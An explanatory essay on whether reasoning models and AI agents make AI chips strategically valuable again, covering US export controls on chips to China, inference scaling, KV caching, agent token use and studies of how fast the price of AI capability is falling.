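# Does inference-time reasoning make AI chips strategically valuable again?

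## What is the argument that reasoning models make AI chips matter more?

AI chips are processors that specialise in the parallel arithmetic behind systems such as ChatGPT. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading ones, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Since late 2024, analysts have disagreed over whether these chips are becoming more or less important to national power. The best AI systems now improve partly by computing more each time someone uses them, which suggests a need for more chips, but the computing required for any given task keeps falling, which suggests a need for fewer.

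AI chips are used both to train models and to run them. In training, a developer runs very large amounts of text through a network of simple processing units and adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the network predicts the text well. These connection strengths, called model weights, are the numbers that make up the finished model. Training may use tens of thousands of chips, but it produces a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes, as Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, points out in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. Anyone with a copy of the file and the necessary chips can run the model, which is called inference. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Each token it writes requires another round of arithmetic, and providers charge by the token.

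For years, most progress came from larger models, more data and more computing during initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinements after that training and from extra computing when models are used. Much of the extra computing goes to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and to agents, which work in a loop, using tools and reading the results, until they finish a task. Using more computing on each task to get better results is called inference scaling.

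The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, describes the purpose in *Silent Saboteurs* as denying China the high-end chips behind current AI and crippling its ability to make substitutes. Washington tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. Policymakers were originally concerned mostly with training, reasoning that a country without enough chips could not build a leading model.

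### Why a rival might only need to wait

That argument had a known weakness before reasoning models existed: the computing needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the drop to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months over twelve years, which compounds to a factor of 262,000. For recent language models, Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for training falls by a factor of about six each year.

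If that rate holds, a developer with a sixth of the leader's computing can repeat the leader's work a year later, and one with a thirty-sixth can repeat it two years later, provided each learns of the same improvements. Extra chips then give the leader a head start of fixed length. Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and that frontier performance, meaning the best available at a given date, reaches consumer hardware within a year.

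The objection became a practical concern in January 2025, when the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1. The model was similar in ability to OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which had been introduced the previous September. R1 was offered at roughly 4% of o1's price, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had also reported spending only $5.6 million to train V3, the model on which R1 was built. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, and Lawfare recorded commentators asking whether the export controls had failed and whether large-scale computing still mattered. Two days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers short of chips were learning to economise.

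The $5.6 million was less surprising than it looked. It covered only the final training run, not staff, hardware purchases or earlier experiments. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* estimated that on existing trends, a final run for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, should by then have cost about $3 million. DeepSeek's cost was therefore roughly in line with the trend. The objection still stands, because it was about that trend.

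### The reply, in premises

Defenders of the strategic value of chips responded within weeks and have since added to their argument. The combined argument, drawn from several authors, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The quality of a result depends on how much computing goes into it at the time of use. OpenAI's announcement of o1, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that the model did consistently better with more time spent thinking. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

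2. Tokens per task rise. Heim's illustration in the ChinaTalk interview is a model that used to answer in one second and now takes ten, occupying chips that other users cannot have in the meantime. (In practice a chip serves many requests together, but a longer answer still takes up more of it.) Agents add to this because they keep calling on the model for as long as the task lasts.

3. Demand grows as prices fall. Cheaper AI finds new uses, and total consumption may rise because each use needs less. Economists call this the Jevons effect. It requires a price elasticity of demand above one, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises use by more than 1%. American chipmakers and data centre companies expected R1 to work this way, Rhodium Group reported in early 2025. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank on national security, holds that efficiency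 gains have indeed failed to reduce total demand.

4. Total inference computing therefore stays scarce. By CNAS's account chip production became a binding constraint in 2026: having more of anything else, such as power or buildings, would not have let companies expand their computing much faster. New chip factories take two to four years to build, and sometimes longer.

The conclusion is that whoever controls the chips keeps an advantage. Just Security argues that as AI systems take on the role of workers, computing capacity could determine how many of them run and how skilled each one is.

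The argument is that chips limit how much a model can be used, as well as who can train one. A rival who downloads R1, or steals the weights of a closed model, avoids the compute needed for training. But every task still requires inference compute, whoever trained the model. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if inference compute per task rose a hundredfold, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks at once. If most of the compute needed for a useful result has moved from training to inference, a copied model is worth less without chips to run it on.

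Reasoning models could make AI chips matter more without making governments' chip controls work better. In *Ban the H20*, Somala accepts that reasoning models, agents and automated research all raise the need for inference, but argues that chips for inference are harder to deny a rival than chips for training, because older chips stay useful for longer.

### Counting the computing

The premises pull on different quantities, some rising and some falling, and a simple identity keeps them apart:

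total computing = tasks completed × (1 / chance of success per attempt) × tokens per attempt × computing per token

The second factor is the average number of attempts per success. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four tries on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) does the same calculation in dollars, dividing the expected cost of one attempt by its chance of success to get the expected cost of one correct answer.

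Suppose, in an invented example, that a reasoning model replaces an older one. The new model uses a tenth as much computing per token but twenty times as many tokens per attempt, and its chance of success is 50% instead of 25%.

| | Older model | Reasoning model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per token | 10 units | 1 unit | one tenth |
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 200,000 | × 20 |
| Chance of success | 25% | 50% | × 2 |
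| Attempts per finished task | 4 | 2 | one half |
| Computing per finished task | 400,000 units | 400,000 units | none |

If tokens become 90% cheaper to produce because they need less computing, but reasoning models use ten times as many tokens per task, each task still needs as much computing as before. Total computing then triples if users ask for three times as many tasks.

If tokens per attempt had risen only fivefold, computing per finished task would have dropped to a quarter, and demand would have had to quadruple just to keep the same chips busy. The identity is true by definition, so it cannot settle the dispute, but it shows that the dispute is about how fast these quantities change relative to one another. It also shows that the output of a fixed stock of chips is the computing they supply divided by the computing per finished task, so a rival with a tenth of the chips and the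 same model finishes a tenth of the tasks.

The term for repeated attempts rests on the assumption that someone can recognise a failure and try again. That is reasonable for a computer program that comes with tests, but much less so for a legal memorandum, because a wrong one may look right. Either the error then gets through or a person has to read every attempt, at a cost that the identity leaves out. Erol and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent. A success rate of 25% across a set of problems might mean that the model solves each problem one time in four, or that it always solves a quarter of them and never solves the rest, in which case retrying is useless. Erol and colleagues deal with this by estimating the success rate for each problem separately. Where the rate is zero, the cost of a correct answer is infinite, however many chips are available.

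Computing per token also varies, even on the same chip. The speed of writing tokens often depends more on a chip's memory than on its arithmetic, so time on a chip is often a better measure of inference than a count of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from November 2026 that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

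### What a fixed capability costs, and what the frontier costs

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the cost of a fixed level of performance, such as a given score on a given test, with the cost of the best performance available, which keeps improving. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given level on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year, but that much of the progress on advanced tests has been possible only with costlier models. These findings are compatible because matching an earlier best result can become cheaper while achieving the latest one remains expensive.

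Pilz and colleagues explain why with a formal model of training. In the model, performance depends on how much money a developer spends on computing, and the same spending buys more performance as hardware and algorithms improve. Each efficiency gain therefore lowers the spending needed to reach a given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and raises the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. The small developer reaches the level the large one had before, while the large developer applies the same gain to far more chips and reaches a higher level.

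This does not hold where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a thousand times more computing would barely improve them. But in direct contests such as trading or litigation, a slight lead may bring most of the reward.

People who say "just wait" are usually talking about a fixed capability. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, for example, includes the claim that smaller, cheaper future models will quickly match today's frontier. People who say that chips matter more than ever are usually talking about the frontier, or about how many copies of a model can run at once. Heim argues that chips matter more, but he accepts the point about fixed capabilities. He told ChinaTalk that any given capability becomes easier to reach over time, and that this makes it hard to build a national security case around particular capabilities.

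A government worried that some group will gain one dangerous skill, such as help with building a weapon, has to watch the cost of that capability, which falls over time, so the skill becomes easier to get. If the worry is a rival with more and better research agents, the capability of the best models and the total stock of chips matter more.

The premises can fail separately, and each needs its own evidence.

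| Claim in the argument | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Results depend on computing at the time of use, and tokens per task rise | Why do reasoning and agent work need so much more computing? |
| The rise in tokens offsets much of the fall in cost per token | Has the price of a finished task fallen as fast as the price of a token? |
| Longer tasks go on absorbing computing and stay worth paying for | Do AI agents get dearer relative to people as tasks get longer? |
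| Demand grows as prices fall | When does cheaper AI increase the total demand for chips? |
| Total inference computing stays scarce | Is computing for inference now the scarce input? |
| Controlling chips gives one state an advantage over another | Does heavier inference make chip export controls more effective? |
| The advantage survives when a rival has copied the model | How far does a shortage of chips limit someone who already has the model? |

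## Why do reasoning and agent work need so much more computing?

A language model does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, whether the token is part of a greeting or a proof. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Each weight used takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 64 billion operations by Epoch AI's method of counting, plus the work of relating it to the text before it. Once training has fixed the weights, the only way to apply more computing to a question is to have the model process more tokens.

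### Three ways to spend more on a task

The most direct way to use more computing on a question is to generate a longer chain of reasoning. A model that answers immediately has to work out the answer with only the computation used to generate a few tokens. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps first, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next. This lets it break a problem into parts, check results and backtrack. Many providers let users set how long the model reasons, with effort levels such as low, high and max.

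Instead of one long attempt, a developer can run many and keep the best. This requires a way to choose, such as running a program against its tests, picking the most common answer, or having another model judge. Imbue (2026), an AI company, used an evolutionary search, in which a model produces candidate solutions and then revises the more promising ones. On ARC-AGI-2, a test made of visual puzzles, the search raised the score of Kimi K2.5 from 12.1% to 34.0%, at $2.67 a puzzle, and that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4%, at $2.42, without changing either model's weights.

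Agents use more computing because they work in turns. The model in a coding agent reads the task and requests an action, such as opening a file. The agent's software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Since the model keeps nothing between calls except the text it receives, each call includes the whole record so far. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 200,000 tokens long after 100 turns, but the model has taken in 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 200,000 tokens, or 10.1 million. In general, *n* turns that add *k* tokens each come to

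total input = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

so twice as many turns means about four times as much input. The figure of 2,000 is close to real use. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, in *TraceLab*, collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and found that a step which lengthened the record added 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average. When a record nears the model's limit, the agent replaces it with a summary and starts growing it again, which happened at least once in about a tenth of the sessions.

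Most agents combine these methods. They reason at each turn, retry what fails, and may launch subagents, which are additional copies of the model that do part of the job.

### Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of computing

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, against the computing used on each question. Each tenfold increase in computing raised accuracy by about the same amount. A second chart showed a similar pattern for the computing used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on problems and the developer's software rewards good answers.

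Repeated attempts are the simplest way to show how such a line can arise. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a test has four equally large groups of problems, which the model solves on average once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts respectively, and a checker recognises every right answer.

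| Attempts per problem | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 100% |

In the middle of the table, each tenfold increase in attempts makes one more group of problems solvable and adds about 25 points to accuracy. The line is straight because the problems' difficulty spans several powers of ten. If all the problems were equally hard, accuracy would rise sharply over a narrow range of attempts and then stop rising. Accuracy probably follows a similar curve as chains of reasoning get longer, because some problems take a few steps to solve and others take a search many times as long.

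In this example the curve levels off because the test runs out of problems. In practice it often levels off earlier, because retrying doesn't help with some problems and wrong answers can be mistaken for right ones. Ord observes that many methods of inference scaling reach a plateau beyond which more computing doesn't help. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual computing might be unable to use most of it. Ord expects the largest benefit where a program can verify the solution, as in much of mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

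### From o3 to the models of 2026

The best-known demonstration came in December 2024, when OpenAI presented results for a preview of o3, o1's successor, on the first ARC-AGI test. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. o3 used up to 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, and Ord points out that its performance had still not levelled off. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second test in the series, reports that the preview scored 76% at an estimated $200 a puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000.

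Nineteen months later, a cheap Chinese model scored slightly higher for two cents. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, gives it 89.0% at about a millionth of the estimated cost of o3's best run. That ratio is a poor measure of the fall in computing, because the o3 figures are estimates, prices also reflect margins and cheaper hardware, and developers have had time to train models on puzzles of this type. Even so, the task clearly no longer requires most of the computing o3 used. Several leading models now score 98.5% on the first test, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% on the second in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

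The second test shows the same fall over a shorter time. V4 Flash scored 61.4% at four cents a puzzle in July 2026, the figure that Gemini 3 Flash had needed Imbue's search and $2.42 to reach in February. (Imbue ran its own evaluation, so the match is only approximate.)

More reasoning effort still improves a single model's score, and the gain depends on how much of the test the model has yet to solve. Going from low to maximum effort raised V4 Flash's score from 84% to 89% on the first test and from 46% to 61.4% on the harder second one. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the curve typically flattens as thinking time increases.

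More reasoning can even make a task cheaper. ARC-AGI-3, the third test, consists of small games without instructions, so the model must discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the cost of the whole test at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning switched off and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. This is probably because a model that works out the rules first wastes fewer moves, and every move requires another call to the model.

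The software around the model mattered as much. In a second set-up, which kept the model's reasoning between calls and condensed long records, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, at a cost of $17,000 to $23,000. It used 49% fewer tokens in this set-up on the games it solved in both.

An expensive result becomes cheap partly because developers also use inference scaling during training. Ord explains the method with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017. DeepMind began with a network that suggested moves without searching ahead. It then added a search that called the network thousands of times per move, which made the program play much better but use far more computing. Next, it trained the network to predict the moves that the network and search chose together. The improved network could play better than before without the search, and DeepMind repeated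 the process. A language model can likewise learn from the best outputs of long reasoning and then need fewer tokens to produce them. The developer bears the cost of the heavy inference during training, and users pay for less of it afterwards.

### What a tenfold increase is worth

Inference and training can partly substitute for each other. Ord draws a rule of thumb from research published in 2021 and 2023: ten times as much inference on a task often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much computing in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. In orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, one of inference is worth 0.5 to 1 of pre-training. He suggests a value within that range for rough estimates:

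effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A hundredfold rise in inference then counts as 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training, a factor of about 25. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27. If each order of magnitude of inference counted as only 0.5 orders of pre-training, the same model would perform like one trained with 10^26, and if it counted as a full order, like one trained with 10^28. The research behind the rule predates reasoning models. Ord offers the rule only for trade-offs near the scale at which developers were then working, and it cannot hold once performance plateaus.

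A developer pays for pre-training once, and the result serves every question. Inference is a new expense with each task, but the user can match the amount to the difficulty, using 1,000 times the normal amount for a deep mathematical problem and no extra for an easy one. Extra inference is by far the cheaper way to get a better answer to a single very hard question, but extra training may well cost less if there are a billion routine questions to answer.

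In early 2025, Ord argued from two pieces of evidence that progress had moved from pre-training to inference. Unnamed employees of leading laboratories had told reporters that models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest gains, and o1's chart showed another way to make progress. Ord also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who described the same change differently. Amodei said developers had begun to scale up reinforcement learning that trains models to generate chains of thought, which uses computing during training.

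Results from 2026 suggest that both descriptions hold, and that training accounts for a large share of performance. The lowest of Astra's twelve scores on ARC-AGI-3, 17.5%, is more than double the 7.78% of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's model of two months earlier. V4 Flash at low effort comes within five points of its maximum on the first test. Such large differences between models and small differences between effort levels point to what the models learned in training. Inference still matters, because a model on low effort still reasons, and Astra plays through many turns even with reasoning switched off.

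### What chips do when they serve a model

The chip time a task takes depends on both the number of tokens and whether the model is reading or writing them, because reading and writing put different demands on the hardware.

In the reading stage, called prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel, and the speed of their arithmetic limits how fast they finish. They also store intermediate results for every token in the KV cache (for "keys and values"), so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for each new token. In the writing stage, called decode, the model produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. At every step the chips have to fetch the model's weights and the stored context from memory, and they finish the arithmetic long before the next data arrive. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can fetch per second,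 therefore limits the speed of decode.

Operators make up for this by batching, or serving many users together. The chips fetch the weights once and use them to compute each user's next token. But each user's stored context is different, so the chips have to fetch it separately.

Epoch AI works through the numbers for Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can fetch 576 terabytes a second, so one pass over the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes, or 868 milliseconds, however many users share them. With 8,000 tokens of input, each user adds about half a millisecond for fetching the stored context, and needs about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic for reading and writing together. The rack can do the arithmetic of one batch's prefill while it waits for data in another's decode, so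 the time for a batch of *B* users is whichever of these is longer:

arithmetic: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds

memory: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

The two are equal at 869 users. Below that number, adding users raises total output much more than it slows each user down. By this formula, a batch of 100 gets about 109,000 tokens a second in total, and a batch of 869 gets about 667,000. Above 869, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users slows everyone down without raising the total.

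When inputs are longer, arithmetic becomes the limit with fewer users. The model relates each token to all those before it, so the arithmetic for this step grows with the square of the input length. At 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 users.

Real racks fall short of these ideal speeds. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design, and estimated that chips achieve about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth. After this correction, a rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The estimate includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, and Kimi's compression of the stored context. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack produces about a third as much output, and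 with 128,000, about a fortieth.

Those last figures are for a rack that processes each input from scratch. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, call fixed tests of this kind an inaccurate measure of real workloads, in which the rack has already processed most of the input.

### How much of an agent's reading is new

The most quoted figure on how many tokens agents use comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study by Bai, Huang and colleagues that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published in April 2026. In the study, eight models worked on 500 real software problems, four times each. An agent used on average 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle answered in one go. The study's summary rounds this to 1,000 times. Nearly all of the extra tokens were input, because the agents reread the same record again and again.

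An agent's token count greatly overstates its computing, because a server that still has the KV cache from the previous turn only has to process what is new. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured this effect in *AgentX Methodology*. It recorded its own staff's sessions with Claude Code and stripped out the content so that others could replay the pattern of requests on different hardware. In the 393 sessions it published, the median request had 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output. Across the larger collection of 8,271 sessions, 99% of the input came from the cache. The published set leaves out sessions with fewer than 20 requests, so it represents long jobs better than quick questions.

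Other datasets show the same pattern. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, the models took in 54.9 billion tokens, but because of caching the servers had to process only 2.34 billion of them from scratch, or about 1 in 23. *CacheWise* (2026), which also used records of Claude Code, estimates that the computation would be orders of magnitude greater without caching. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, looked at 600 published runs of coding agents and found that charging all input at the full price would overstate their cost about sevenfold.

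Small differences in the hit rate, the share of input that comes from the cache, have large effects on how much the server must compute. At 99% it processes one input token in a hundred, and at the 95.7% that Zhu and colleagues measured it processes more than four. Most of their misses came after the developer paused to read or type, because the server had meanwhile cleared the cache to make room for other users. Without enough memory to keep the cache, the server had to process 3.8 tokens a second time for every new one.

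Chips must still hold cached text in memory and fetch it for every token they write. On Epoch AI's figures for Kimi, the stored context takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or roughly 5 gigabytes for the median AgentX request. In a batch of about 100 such requests, the stored context takes up as much memory as the model's weights. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, it would take about 1,800 requests to reach that size. Long sessions therefore undo much of the benefit of batching and make memory a larger part of what an operator needs from a chip.

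Prices show the same shift. Providers usually charge a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, yet it made up 59.5% of the cost of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, compared with 11.2% for everything the models wrote. Anthropic cut its price for cached text by three quarters between its previous model and Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that evaluates models, calculated that an average task on one broad set of tests cost $3.76 with Fable 5.1 and would have cost about $5.16 without that cut.

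Each turn requires another pass over the record, so the number of turns matters more than how much each one adds. Kumar found that the number of turns accounts for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the average length of the tool results accounts for only 4%. Many turns achieve little. Bai and colleagues found that, on a given problem, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files far more in the costlier runs. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest of the four runs to the next and then stopped rising. This is weaker evidence against inference scaling than it seems, because runs that go wrong tend to become long and the larger budgets were not assigned at random.

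The run that used the most tokens on a problem typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Difficulty explained only part of the differences between problems. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take a person less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 did, and the gap remained on problems that every model solved. Kimi K2 also had the lowest accuracy of the eight models. It used about 2 million more tokens on the problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

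## Has the price of a finished task fallen as fast as the price of a token?

A lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper result, because models use very different numbers of tokens. Several researchers have therefore tracked the price of an answer. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, which did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the drop at 725-fold.

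Few prices have fallen that fast, but every study that tracks the price of reaching a fixed test score finds a steep decline. It is less clear how much of the decline comes from needing less computing, and whether buyers benefit when their tasks get harder each year.

### The price of a fixed test score

In an earlier estimate, from 2025, Epoch AI set milestones on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, and recorded each time a cheaper model matched or beat one. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. A line fitted through the six record prices for that milestone falls by a factor of 40 a year, while the first and last prices alone imply a factor of about 27.

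Across all the milestones, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The upper figure deserves little weight because it matches the trend for GPT-4o's score on the same exam, which is based on four models released within seven months. Their price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 62-fold, and the fitted line extends that pace to a full year. Epoch AI also cautioned that the fastest declines all came from the last year of its data and might not persist.

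These are prices per token, so the method treats two models with the same token price as equally cheap, even if one reasons for ten times as long and each of its answers costs ten times as much. This made little difference in early 2025, because none of the models that set price records was a reasoning model. It would make a large difference for later models.

*The Price of Progress*, a study from MIT, corrects for this by working out what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark. Its authors multiplied the tokens a model used by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond, problems in the style of the AIME contest, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They then fitted an equation of this form to each benchmark:

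log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + *b* × score + *c* × time

The coefficient *c* gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. For the main estimate, the authors kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, because a sensible buyer would ignore the rest. Among those, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, as already mentioned. When they included every model, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. The estimate for software is the least certain because it comes from 19 models, compared with 93 for GPQA Diamond.

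The rate also depended on the level of performance. The cost of scoring in the highest band on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of scoring in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

The most recent large estimate is higher. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. The annual factor falls in a fairly narrow range across subjects, with 7 to 10 for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics. Roodman and Bye calculate that the overall decline is six times as fast as that in the price of computing and four times as fast as that in the price of DNA sequencing.

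The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. This would also explain why prices fell fastest in the highest band of the MIT study. A rival who plans to wait for a capability to become affordable saves the most money in the first few months, though some of that saving comes only from the premium disappearing.

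Two other estimates fall on either side. *The Price of Progress* reports that Erol and colleagues, whose measure includes the cost of failed attempts in the price of a correct answer, found that the price fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on the harder AIME. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by CatalystNeuro, uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task and estimates that the cost fell about thirtyfold over the previous year. None of the studies finds that the price of a fixed score has stopped falling, but they use different tests and periods, and it may not fall at a single rate.

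A test score is an incomplete measure of finished work. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira pointed out that real work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and predicted that the total cost would fall much more slowly. The comment offers no data, but the arithmetic supports it where checking is expensive. If a person spends $20 worth of time on checking, cutting the model's bill from $1 to 10 cents lowers the total from $21 to $20.10.

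### How much of the fall is a fall in computing

Prices can fall because a task needs less computing, because chips get cheaper, or because sellers accept lower profits. Only the first lets existing chips do more work.

*The Price of Progress* separates the effects of competition, hardware prices and algorithms using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because many companies offer the same open model, competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. The study therefore treats the fall in open-model prices as mostly technical and attributes the faster decline among closed models to competition. Dividing the open-model trend by the fall in hardware prices leaves a factor of about three a year, which the study attributes to better algorithms. It defines these broadly to include better training data, designs that use only part of the model for each token,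 and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs.

The estimate is rough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it as 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It also depends on hosts of open models selling near cost. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the decline came from investors subsidizing AI companies that run at a loss. Subsidies are less likely to distort the open-model trend than the large laboratories' prices, but some hosts may also sell below cost to win customers.

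For a country that cannot buy more chips, this factor of three matters more than the factor of 13, because the country gains nothing from thinner profit margins at American companies or from new chips it is not allowed to buy. If the central estimate holds and the country has access to the same improvements, its existing chips can finish about three times as many tasks of the same kind after one year and ten times as many after two. At the ends of the confidence interval, the two-year figure would be 2.4 or 46.

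### What happened to prices across the market

Studies that hold the score fixed follow the cheapest model that is good enough, but many buyers use other models. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford (not the Zhu of *TraceLab*) examines how prices changed across the whole market. The data are 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, between February 2024 and August 2026.

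Statistical agencies usually measure software prices by following the same product from month to month. This method misses most of the improvement in AI, which comes from new models released at old prices. If a developer charges $10 per million tokens for one model and then releases a better one at the same price, an index that follows individual models records no change, although buyers now get more for their money.

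To account for the improvement, Zhu first gives each model a single capability score. It comes from 4,605 results on 64 benchmarks, and the calculation allows for some benchmarks being harder than others and some separating strong models from weak ones more sharply. A second equation then relates prices to capability:

log(price per token) = constant + premium × capability + effect of the month

The month effects show how the price of a token changes when capability stays the same. Zhu estimates the equation over overlapping 13-month periods and joins the results, because the premium for capability shrank over time. One more unit of capability multiplied the price by about 2.2 in the earlier periods and by about 1.6 in the later ones.

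Between January 2025 and August 2026, prices fell by about 9% a year for unchanged models and about 52% a year at constant capability. These are yearly declines of 0.10 and 0.73 in the natural log of price. An index that follows the same models misses 87% of the decline in log terms.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, groups models into tiers and finds somewhat slower declines. The price of a token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or yearly declines of about 47% and 36%. From 2020 to 2026, token prices fell about 600-fold.

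A decline of about 50% a year is far slower than a 13-fold one, probably mainly because Zhu's index gives every listed price equal weight, even when a better and cheaper model is available. Roodman's estimate uses only the cheapest way to reach each score. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model sees prices fall at close to Roodman's rate, while one who stays with the same model sees them fall by little more than the 9%.

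Zhu also uses list prices, which leave out discounts for cached text, bulk jobs and large contracts. These discounts have grown, so the prices buyers paid probably fell faster than the index. The omission matters most for agents, because nearly all of their input is cached text.

### The same ranking, a different price trend

Any such estimate depends on the benchmarks behind it. If a model's training data included a benchmark's questions, its score overstates its ability. A cheap new model can then seem to offer an old capability at a lower price because it has partly memorised the answers.

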